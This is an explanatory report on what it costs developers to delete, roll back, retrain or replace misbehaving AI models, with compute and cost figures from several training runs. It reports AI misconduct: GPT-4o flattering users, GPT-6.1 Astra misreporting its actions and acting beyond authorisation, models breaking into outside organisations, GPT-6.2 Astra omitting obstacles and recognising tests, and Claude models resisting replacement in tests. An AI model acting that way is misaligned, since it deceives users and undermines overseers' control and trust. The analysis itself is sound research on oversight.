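# What it costs a developer to delete, roll back, fine-tune or replace a misbehaving AI model

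## What can a developer do with a misbehaving model, and what counts as a cost?

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer, meaning the company or institute that trains the model, produces them through weeks or months of computation rather than writing them by hand. So when a model misbehaves, there is no faulty line of code to correct, as there would be in ordinary software. The developer can delete the model, return to an earlier version, train it further to try to remove the fault, or replace it with a different model.

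Misbehaviour ranges from flattering users to breaking into outside organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. In September 2026 OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That model did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all of which came to light between July and September 2026. Meta attributed its case to a misconfigured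 security test that gave the model access to the internet. If that is the whole explanation, the test needs repair, and deleting, rolling back, fine-tuning or replacing the model would not fix it.

### How a model is made

How a developer repairs a model depends on which stage of training introduced the fault. The first stage, pretraining, takes most of the computation. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data in a stage called mid-training. The model still predicts the next token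 during mid-training, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) counts this stage as part of pretraining.

Pretraining produces a base model, which writes fluently but makes a poor product. Ohm points out in *Focusing on Fine-Tuning* (2024) that GPT-4's base model would produce racist speech or instructions for bioweapons, and had no particular ability to hold a conversation.

Post-training turns the base model into something a company can sell. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The order of these steps varies between developers. OpenAI describes supervised fine-tuning first and RL second, while the K2 Team ran RL on its largest model first and finished with a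 round of supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's reward signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT-4o fault seems to have come from post-training. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. If that explanation is right, the base model was sound and there was no reason to repeat pretraining.

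Testing comes next. OpenAI's May 2025 list of tests includes automated test sets for mathematics, coding and chat, hands-on use by in-house experts, safety tests, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and a trial with a small number of users. At the time, OpenAI used its measurements of deception mostly to track progress, and they did not by themselves stop a launch. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to treating such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

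A developer can keep changing a model after releasing it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, each with new post-training and all under the same name. A person using GPT-4o therefore gets whichever version OpenAI is serving at the time.

Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment. Each training step adjusts the weights after one batch of text (about 34 million tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model). The K2 Team saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, then deletes most of the older ones to save space, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. Each training stage starts from the checkpoint produced by the previous stage, so the boundaries between stages are natural places to return to. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a smaller model trained on AMD chips, accompanies a release of checkpoints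 from every major stage, from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning to RL. Both are open projects that exist partly to publish such material. It is harder to know how often OpenAI or Anthropic save checkpoints and how long they keep them.

A checkpoint's weights are enough to run the model. To resume training without disruption, the developer also needs the optimizer state, a record that the training algorithm keeps of its recent adjustments. Training can continue without it. The K2 Team discarded the optimizer state when it changed its data mix partway through pretraining, then raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) gradually over 1,000 steps to let the model stabilise.

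### The four responses

| Response | What the developer keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Data, code, and any other model or checkpoint it spares | The model's weights, for good |
| Rollback | An earlier finished version, or an earlier checkpoint | Whatever training added after that point |
| Corrective fine-tuning | The faulty model, as the starting point for more training | Nothing on purpose, though some abilities may suffer |
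| Replacement | The product around the model, and usually the old weights in storage | The faulty model's place in service, and anything only it did well |

Deleting a model means erasing its weights, so that nobody can run it or train it again. Withdrawing a model means taking it out of service, or never releasing it, while keeping the weights in storage. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra in this sense when it called the model off. What Anthropic calls retirement is also a form of withdrawal, because it normally ends public access while the company keeps the weights internally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

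Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has released or put to significant internal use. It describes this as a low-cost step. The main expense is keeping models available to the public, which grows in cost and complexity roughly in line with the number of models. The promise doesn't cover a faulty model that testers catch before release or significant internal use.

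"Rollback" also has two meanings, with very different costs. In a version rollback, the developer goes back to serving an earlier, finished version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. It completed the rollout of the bad update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began moving traffic back to the previous version on Monday. The switch took around 24 hours and required no new training, because the previous version already existed.

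In a training rollback, the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and redoes the training that followed it. The K2 Team did this 40 times while pretraining its largest model, and the deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps. The team distinguishes a rollback from a restart, which resumes from the latest checkpoint and loses at most 250 steps. Nearly all the rollbacks followed loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error, so they show how rollbacks work but provide little evidence about deceit or overreach.

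The K2 Team's automatic monitor checks training loss every 30 minutes, so it detects a spike almost immediately. But developers may not discover a behavioural fault until after release, as happened with GPT-4o. By then, they have built several later stages on top of the checkpoint where the fault began.

Corrective fine-tuning changes a faulty model's weights by training it further, whereas a training rollback starts from a point before the fault. The K2 Team's 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models tended to fall into repetitive loops, so the team collected examples of the looping and added a brief extra stage of training to discourage it. A prompt patch is an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. OpenAI pushed one out late on the Sunday night, before the GPT-4o rollback had begun, to soften the worst of the flattery. A patch is fast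 and nearly free, but it does not change the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the instruction gets the old behaviour back. Ohm also classes filters, which block certain inputs or outputs, as changes that leave the model as it was.

Replacement means swapping the faulty model for a different one, either the developer's own or another company's. The distinction between replacement and a version rollback is partly a matter of naming, since the earlier GPT-4o was also a different set of weights. In practice, they differ because users have already used the earlier version, while a replacement may be new to them.

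### Who can use them

All four responses are available only to someone who holds the model's weights. A business that pays to use a supplier's model over the internet doesn't hold them. If the model misbehaves, the business can switch to another version that the supplier still offers, or to another supplier.

Even the first of those depends on when the supplier retires its models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, after which requests to it fail, and advises customers to test their applications on the new model well before then. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on its own platforms on 30 November. A customer on those platforms who found a fault in the recommended successor in December could not go back to Sonnet 4.5.

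Customers can also write their own prompt patches and add their own filters, and some can fine-tune the model. Ohm notes that the company that pretrains a model decides who else may train it further. In 2024, for example, OpenAI sold fine-tuning of its GPT-3.5 model to anyone with an account, and Meta let people download the weights of its Llama models. Someone with downloaded weights is in much the same position as a developer, at least for that copy. The original developer can then no longer delete every copy of the model, because it can erase only its own.

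### What counts as a cost

The cost of deleting, rolling back, fine-tuning or replacing a misbehaving model has five parts: compute for reruns, staff time, repeated testing, days without the model, and the risk that the fault remains or a new one appears.

Compute is the easiest cost to count. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Most of it goes into pretraining, which took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train and evaluate the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model. Staff time is much harder to find in published figures. Ettinger and colleagues give a figure of $2.75 million for those 56 days, which covers the chips at $2 per GPU-hour but no salaries. Yet people make many of the decisions. For example, the K2 Team deliberately lets its monitor keep restarting a run from the same checkpoint, because repeated failures at one step are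 a sign that an engineer should step in and decide how far back to go.

Testing takes both compute and people. Ettinger and colleagues found that repeatedly evaluating checkpoints between training stages took a significant share of resources, which reports of pretraining hours leave out. A developer that changes a model's weights has to repeat at least some of these tests, because the earlier results came from the model before the change.

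A developer loses revenue while its model is unavailable, and its own researchers are held up if they were counting on using it. In November 2026 Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also said that the six-week delay was a precaution that no particular safety problem had prompted, so the case shows that waiting is expensive but not how much it costs to wait for a repair.

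The remaining item in the sum is the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of whatever the failure leads to. One stretch of the K2 Team's pretraining shows how shallow rollbacks, which repeat less training, can fail again and again. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, but the spike came back. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there, and the run got past that point only after a deeper rollback to step 196,000. New spikes then appeared a few hundred steps later, and the team resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got the run through the stretch.

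A change can also break something that worked before, which engineers call a regression. One example is GPT-4o's flattery after the April update. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, and the combined model generally did well in automatic tests and a user trial. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. How much passing the tests lowers the risk of a regression depends on whether they check the behaviour that breaks.

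### Money already spent

Suppose a training run cost 100 units, the resulting model lies about its work, and a repair would cost 5. The 100 is a sunk cost because the developer has spent it whether it now repairs, shelves or erases the model, so it is no reason to prefer one choice over another. The forward cost of the repair, meaning what the developer still has to pay, is 5, and this is the cost to weigh against what the repaired model would be worth.

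If the repaired model would bring in 30, spending 5 on the repair is worthwhile, even though the project as a whole loses 75. If it would bring in only 3, the developer should not repair it, even though that means writing off the 100 already spent. Focusing on the 100 can tempt people to rescue a model because it was expensive, or to refuse to spend another 5 because the project has already cost too much.

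"Worth" here has to mean worth compared with the next best option. If the developer has an older model that would bring in 27 with no further spending, the repair brings in only 3 more but costs 5, so the older model is the better choice. The comparison should also include the harm a faulty model does while it stays in service, since ending that harm is a large part of the reason for any of the responses.

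The developer can't recover the money it spent on training, but as long as it stores the weights, it can still repair the model for 5. If it erases every copy, including intermediate checkpoints, and later wants the model back, it has to pay for the whole training run again at the going price, and this second payment is a forward cost.

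## What does deleting a model throw away?

A developer that reruns a deleted model's training does not have to repeat the experiments it used to work out how to set up the run. At companies building frontier models, the most capable of their time, such research uses far more compute than the run itself.

### What a frontier model costs

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) examined three companies and found that final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of their research spending on compute. A final run here means all the training behind a released model, from pretraining to the end of post-training. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

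| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI total is less certain. It comes from Epoch AI, the research group that also published Denain and Wu's article, and is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed two years, which doubles research spending for 2024 to $2 billion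 and brings the total to $5 billion. The documents also relied on forecasts for the last quarter of the year.

Denain and Wu worked out most of the final-run costs from the amount of arithmetic in each run, counted in FLOP (single operations such as an addition or a multiplication):

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

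Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training actually reaches. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, that run would cost between $22 million and $112 million. Going from 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour to 15% and $3.00 raises any such estimate nearly fivefold, and the uncertainty about FLOP widens the range further.

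The estimates have other weaknesses. For RL, Denain and Wu give utilisation as 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, and halving utilisation doubles the estimated cost. MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is slightly too low because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo. The gap between MiniMax and the other two companies may therefore be noise. The conclusion that final runs were a minority of the spending at all three is much safer.

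GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on final training runs. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the amount of computation used, so it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the price per chip-hour. Its ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Epoch gives these inputs but no total. Taking the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, which suits ranges this wide, gives 185 million chip-hours and about $390 million. Using all the low ends gives $130 million and all the high ends $1.2 billion, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

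Chips are only part of the cost of developing a model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the full development cost of four older models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Staff pay, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Hardware for GPT-4 cost an estimated $90 million over the whole development, which implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million. The hardware estimate counts only the value the chips lost while they were used to develop the model. The chips for GPT-4's training run cost about $800 million to buy, but a developer that deletes a model still has its chips.

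Cottier and colleagues also estimated that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run. OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was about ten times what it spent on final runs. The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues counted only work towards a particular model, using evidence about GPT-3 and other models from 2020 to 2022. Epoch's total covers everything OpenAI's researchers did in a year, much of which would have gone towards later models or no model at all. Applying the older ratio to GPT-4.5's $390 million final run gives an estimate of $470 million to $1.6 billion for all the compute used to develop it, before salaries. This extrapolates a long way from much smaller models, but the result is probably the right order of magnitude.

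### What a rebuild would cost

Deleting a model leaves the training data, code, experimental results and engineers' know-how intact, unless the developer erases or loses those too. With these, rebuilding GPT-4.5 would cost about $390 million in compute at 2024 prices, plus the staff and testing for one run, and would take three to five and a half months. Based on the older ratio, the developer would avoid repeating between $80 million and $1.2 billion of other compute. Cheaper chips and better training methods would also lower the price of the rerun.

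Denain and Wu make a similar point about competitors, which could learn what works from the leading companies and match their results for a fraction of the original cost. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax seems to do this but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. But a developer rebuilding its own model has a much easier job than a competitor, because it already has the training recipe.

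A developer replacing a misbehaving model also has to know what to change, because repeating the same training exactly would probably reproduce the fault. If the developer doesn't know which data or reward signal was responsible, it has to run new experiments to find out, and small experiments may miss a fault that only shows up in large models.

In the worst case, the developer has to guess at the cause of the misbehavior, train a full model and test it. If each guess had an even chance of being right, the developer would need two full runs on average, or about $780 million for a model like GPT-4.5. If the chance were one in five, it would need an average of five runs, or nearly $2 billion, which could exceed the cost of developing the model the first time.

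If the fault came from post-training, a developer that kept the base model can retrain for much less than one that deleted it too. Epoch AI assumes that the extra training behind OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, took 1% to 30% as much compute as training their base models. At those proportions, testing each guess about what went wrong in a model the size of GPT-4.5 would cost roughly $4 million to $120 million.

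Any text the model has already written also remains after the developer deletes its weights, and training later models on that text can pass the fault on to them.

### What OpenAI kept of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced this choice in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, in both ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model handles without human help.

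In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately. Digital Trends adds that when the model continued without permission, it sometimes used outside tools or services even though this could be unsafe.

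The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before the work is complete. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. An agent that keeps going despite every obstacle may also ignore limits its user has set. If persistence and overreach are linked in this way, training out the overreach could also remove some of the persistence that made the new model attractive.

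OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the model, but it kept the base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base, investigate the cause of the deceptive behaviour and use RL that rewards the correct behaviour. The withdrawal wasted fairly little compute, since the pretraining remained usable. These press accounts all relay a single Wall Street Journal report and give no test scores, so it is hard to judge how much worse the model had become.

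Other models with the 6.1 label went ahead, including GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October. OpenAI says Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). It is unclear whether Terra shares a base model with the cancelled Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is the model most likely to have been built from the cancelled one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for the hardest projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not name its base model, but the timing suggests that OpenAI reused the cancelled model's base. OpenAI launched Astra 50 days after the cancellation, and had paused training of its most capable systems for part of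 that time. By comparison, Epoch's low estimate for GPT-4.5's final training run is 90 days. However, OpenAI could have had another base model ready.

If GPT-6.2 Astra uses the old base, the repair seems to have worked only in part. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the faults that got GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether the new model is more honest than the cancelled one. OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

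Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks before GPT-6.2 arrived, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed GPT-6 Astra on a general index of model ability, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra might have kept OpenAI ahead. Deleting GPT-6.1 Astra's base model would have left OpenAI with the same gap in its product line and possibly a new pretraining run to pay for.

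### When deletion makes sense

Withdrawing a model already stops it from harming users. Deletion adds only the assurance that nobody can run the developer's copy later. The developer should pay for that assurance if

$$p \times H > q \times R + K$$

where *p* is the chance that someone steals or misuses the stored weights, *H* is the harm that would follow, *q* is the chance that the developer will want the model back, *R* is the cost of rebuilding it and *K* is the value of studying it. The cost of storage is small enough to leave out. Suppose that rebuilding costs $390 million, there is a 10% chance of wanting the model back, and studying it is worth nothing. Keeping the weights is then worth $39 million. If the chance of theft or misuse is 1%, deletion pays only when the expected harm is above $3.9 billion. Apart from the rebuild cost, these numbers are invented, but they give a feel for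 how bad the harm has to be.

Such harm is plausible for a model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security, one way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human involvement. But *H* should include only the harm that deletion would prevent, which excludes harm from copies already stolen. A thief who can reach a withdrawn model can probably reach the developer's other models too, and if one of those is nearly as capable, deleting the withdrawn one achieves little. Encrypting the file and moving it offline would remove much of the same risk without losing the model.

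Sometimes a developer is forced to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos from deactivated accounts. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Both cases were about how the companies handled data rather than how the models behaved.

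These orders also covered the unlawfully held data, so a company subject to one can't repeat the old training run without replacing or leaving out that data. Developers have no dependable way to remove one source's influence from finished weights, so an order about a small part of a frontier model's training data could force the developer to discard the results of the whole final training run.

US companies that expect a lawsuit also have to preserve relevant evidence, which might include a misbehaving model. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Deleting a faulty model during a case about its developer's safety practices would be legally risky.

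Deleting a misbehaving model destroys the best evidence of what went wrong. OpenAI's search for the root cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, for example, would be much harder without a copy of the model to test. When nobody can locate a fault, the developer can't trust any repair and has good reason not to run the model for customers, but it can withdraw the model without erasing it.

Intermediate checkpoints also help a developer find when a fault arose. If the fault appears at some point in training and then persists, the developer can test the middle checkpoint, see which half of training contains the change, and repeat the process on that half. With 64 checkpoints, this takes about six tests. The method suits post-training best, because a fault such as lying about having done a task can't appear in a base model that can't yet carry out tasks.

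In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models, citing research as one reason. Retiring a model restricts research on it, and researchers may want to compare old and new models on a test devised later. Anthropic also pointed to tests in which Claude models sometimes misbehaved to avoid being replaced. If a model's expectations about its future affect its behavior, a developer's reputation for deleting faulty models could encourage models to hide their faults. The evidence for this comes from artificial scenarios, so this reason for keeping a model deserves less weight than the model's research value.

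A developer that withdraws a faulty model but keeps it could still release it later for bad reasons. For example, a competitor's launch may persuade managers that the fault was never so serious. Deleting the model removes that temptation, but if the company keeps the base model and repeats the same post-training, it can get much the same faulty model back fairly cheaply. To rule that out, it would have to delete the base model too, and pay for pretraining again if it wanted a sound model of the same size.

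## How much work does a rollback lose?

A developer that stored its earlier models can return to one without paying for a new base model. How much work it loses depends on how far back it has to go. It can put the previous finished version back into service in hours with no training, but returning to a checkpoint from the middle of training can mean repeating weeks of work.

### Returning to the previous version

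On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It patched the prompt late on the 27th and began rolling the update back on the 28th. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

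OpenAI lost one update's worth of post-training in the rollback. The update had combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Some of these changes may have had little to do with the flattery, but the rollback removed them too, because there is no simple way to remove one change from a finished set of weights. OpenAI was releasing a major update about every ten weeks, so each one probably took only months of work, and much of that work was reusable. OpenAI still had the base model and the previous version, and presumably the data and code behind each change, so it could try the changes again separately.

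OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored an earlier version without repairing anything in it. When OpenAI announced the rollback, it was still testing fixes for the flattery and planned to change how it collected and weighed users' feedback. It described the earlier version as more balanced but gave no measurements. Its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so the earlier version may well have had a milder form of the same fault.

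The rollback lost little work largely because OpenAI noticed the problem within days. If it had noticed only after two more updates with the same weakness in their reward signals, the last sound version would have been three updates back. At one update every ten weeks, users would have returned to a model about seven months old, and OpenAI would have lost three rounds of post-training instead of one.

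### The bill for each stage of training

A training rollback costs as much as redoing the training that followed the chosen checkpoint. Few developers publish their spending for each stage of training, but usable figures exist for four quite different models.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists its costs briefly and clearly. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) covers a smaller model that the Italian company Engineering Group trained from scratch. Ettinger and colleagues mostly give figures for Olmo 3 in days instead of GPU-hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon v3.3, which the Indian company Gnani.AI made by training an NVIDIA base model further on Indian languages.

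| Model | Pretraining | Later base training | Post-training | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 119,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.18% |
| EngGPT2 | 235,000 GPU-hours | 14,000 GPU-hours | 4,000 GPU-hours | 1.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | 44.5 days | 2.5 days | 9 days | 16% of the days |
| Evon v3.3 | NVIDIA's, not in the bill | about 35,250 GPU-hours | 17,968 GPU-hours | 34% of Gnani's own hours |

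"Later base training" here means mid-training and context extension, which is extra training on long documents so the model can handle long inputs. For Evon it also includes a large round of continued pretraining. Evon's post-training consisted of 17,205 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 763 of RL. The four developers used different chips, so the shares are easier to compare than the hours.

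On the 2,048-chip cluster DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, repeating all of the model's post-training would take about two and a half hours, compared with 54 days for its pretraining. At the DeepSeek-V3 report's price of $2 per GPU-hour, rolling back to the base model would discard $10,000 worth of work from a $5.6 million training run.

The $10,000 figure is misleadingly low because it covers only DeepSeek-V3's own training. DeepSeek taught the model to reason by distillation, which means training it on the output of another model, in this case one from the company's R1 series. The figure leaves out what DeepSeek spent on R1. If R1's answers had caused a fault, returning to the base model and repeating the distillation would have brought the fault back unless DeepSeek had repaired or replaced R1 first.

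The bill also excludes earlier research and trial runs, which a rollback doesn't repeat. But a repeated run can fail, so an estimate of its cost should allow for failures. Gnani's figures leave out retries and discarded runs, as well as tests, experiments and the computing used to translate training data, so a real rerun would probably cost more than Gnani's bill. The Olmo 3 figures are more useful here because they include crashes and restarts.

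Evon's 34% is large mainly because NVIDIA had already done the pretraining, and including NVIDIA's hours would make it much smaller. But Gnani would not have to repeat those hours in a rollback, so returning to the start of post-training would lose a third of its recorded training. If the fault was already in NVIDIA's model, Gnani would need a different base model or an earlier checkpoint from NVIDIA.

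A rollback also takes longer than its GPU-hours suggest. EngGPT2's post-training used only 1.6% of the GPU-hours but lasted about 10 days, roughly a quarter of the whole schedule, compared with 23 days for pretraining. Ciarfaglia and colleagues used up to 512 chips for pretraining but between 16 and 64 for post-training, when the chips ran at well below 10% of their peak speed. During post-training the model generates text, and the chips often wait for each other or for evaluations to finish. At €2 per GPU-hour, returning to EngGPT2's base model would waste only about €8,000 of computing but delay the release by about a week and a half.

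### Why post-training now costs more to lose

DeepSeek-V3's tiny post-training cost was fairly typical for its time. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to gain much more from post-training by producing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

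Epoch AI illustrates the change with round numbers. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. Returning to the base model would lose $2 million of work in both cases, which is 1% of the larger training bill and 9% of the smaller one. The dollar figures are illustrative (the previous chapter's inputs gave about $390 million for GPT-4.5), and the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

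Developers then increased post-training. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. It cites one estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training would become $200 million in eight months, as much as pretraining the larger model in the example. In September 2025, Epoch AI didn't expect growth that fast to last much more than a year.

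Developers' reports confirm that post-training's share of training cost has risen. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. If pretraining took about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3's, post-training took at least 266,000, over fifty times as many as DeepSeek-V3's post-training a year earlier. On the same 2,048 chips, returning to the base model would discard more than five days of post-training, up from two and a half hours for DeepSeek-V3.

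*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the AI coding tool maker Cursor, reports using 20 times as much RL as for the previous version, on the same pretrained model. It also reports that post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining, so going back to the base model would discard more than half of the total compute. Cursor gives no GPU-hours, and its comparison with pretraining covers all post-training, not just RL. Such a ratio would also be easier to reach with a small base model.

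The share may not keep rising. DeepSeek says its V3.2 model knows less about the world than leading closed models because it had less training compute overall, and the obvious remedy is more pretraining. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. None of these figures covers OpenAI's or Anthropic's current models, so I can only guess at their share, but I would be surprised if it were still as low as 1%.

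### How far back: Olmo 3 as an example

Olmo 3 Think is the best case for working out how much training time each depth of rollback loses, because Ettinger and colleagues report how long every stage took. Pretraining took 44.5 days, mid-training about 1.5 days and context extension about one day. Post-training consisted of about two days of supervised fine-tuning, then about two days of preference tuning (in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers), then about five days of RL. After releasing the model, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

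The table's cost for the original 56 days uses Ettinger and colleagues' rate of $2 per GPU-hour for all 1,024 chips in the cluster. The extra 21 days of RL add about $226,000.

| Return to | Lost from Olmo 3 Think | Lost from Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Start of RL | 5 days, $0.25 million | 26 days, $0.47 million |
| Base model | 9 days, $0.44 million | 30 days, $0.67 million |
| Start of mid-training | 11.5 days, $0.57 million | 32.5 days, $0.79 million |
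| The beginning | 56 days, $2.75 million | 77 days, $2.98 million |

Rolling back to the base model loses 16% of the original model's training time and 39% of Olmo 3.1's. Nearly all of the increase comes from one longer RL run. The dollar figures for the shallower rollbacks are probably too high, since post-training didn't always need the whole cluster.

A rerun could also be cheaper than the original because the team would already know which settings work. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Repeating only the best run would take 9,216 GPU-hours instead of 36,864, saving about $55,000. It would still take 36 hours, because the original four ran in parallel. Some of the original delay was also bad luck, as an unstable cluster stretched the preference tuning over several days and lost the team at least a day of RL.

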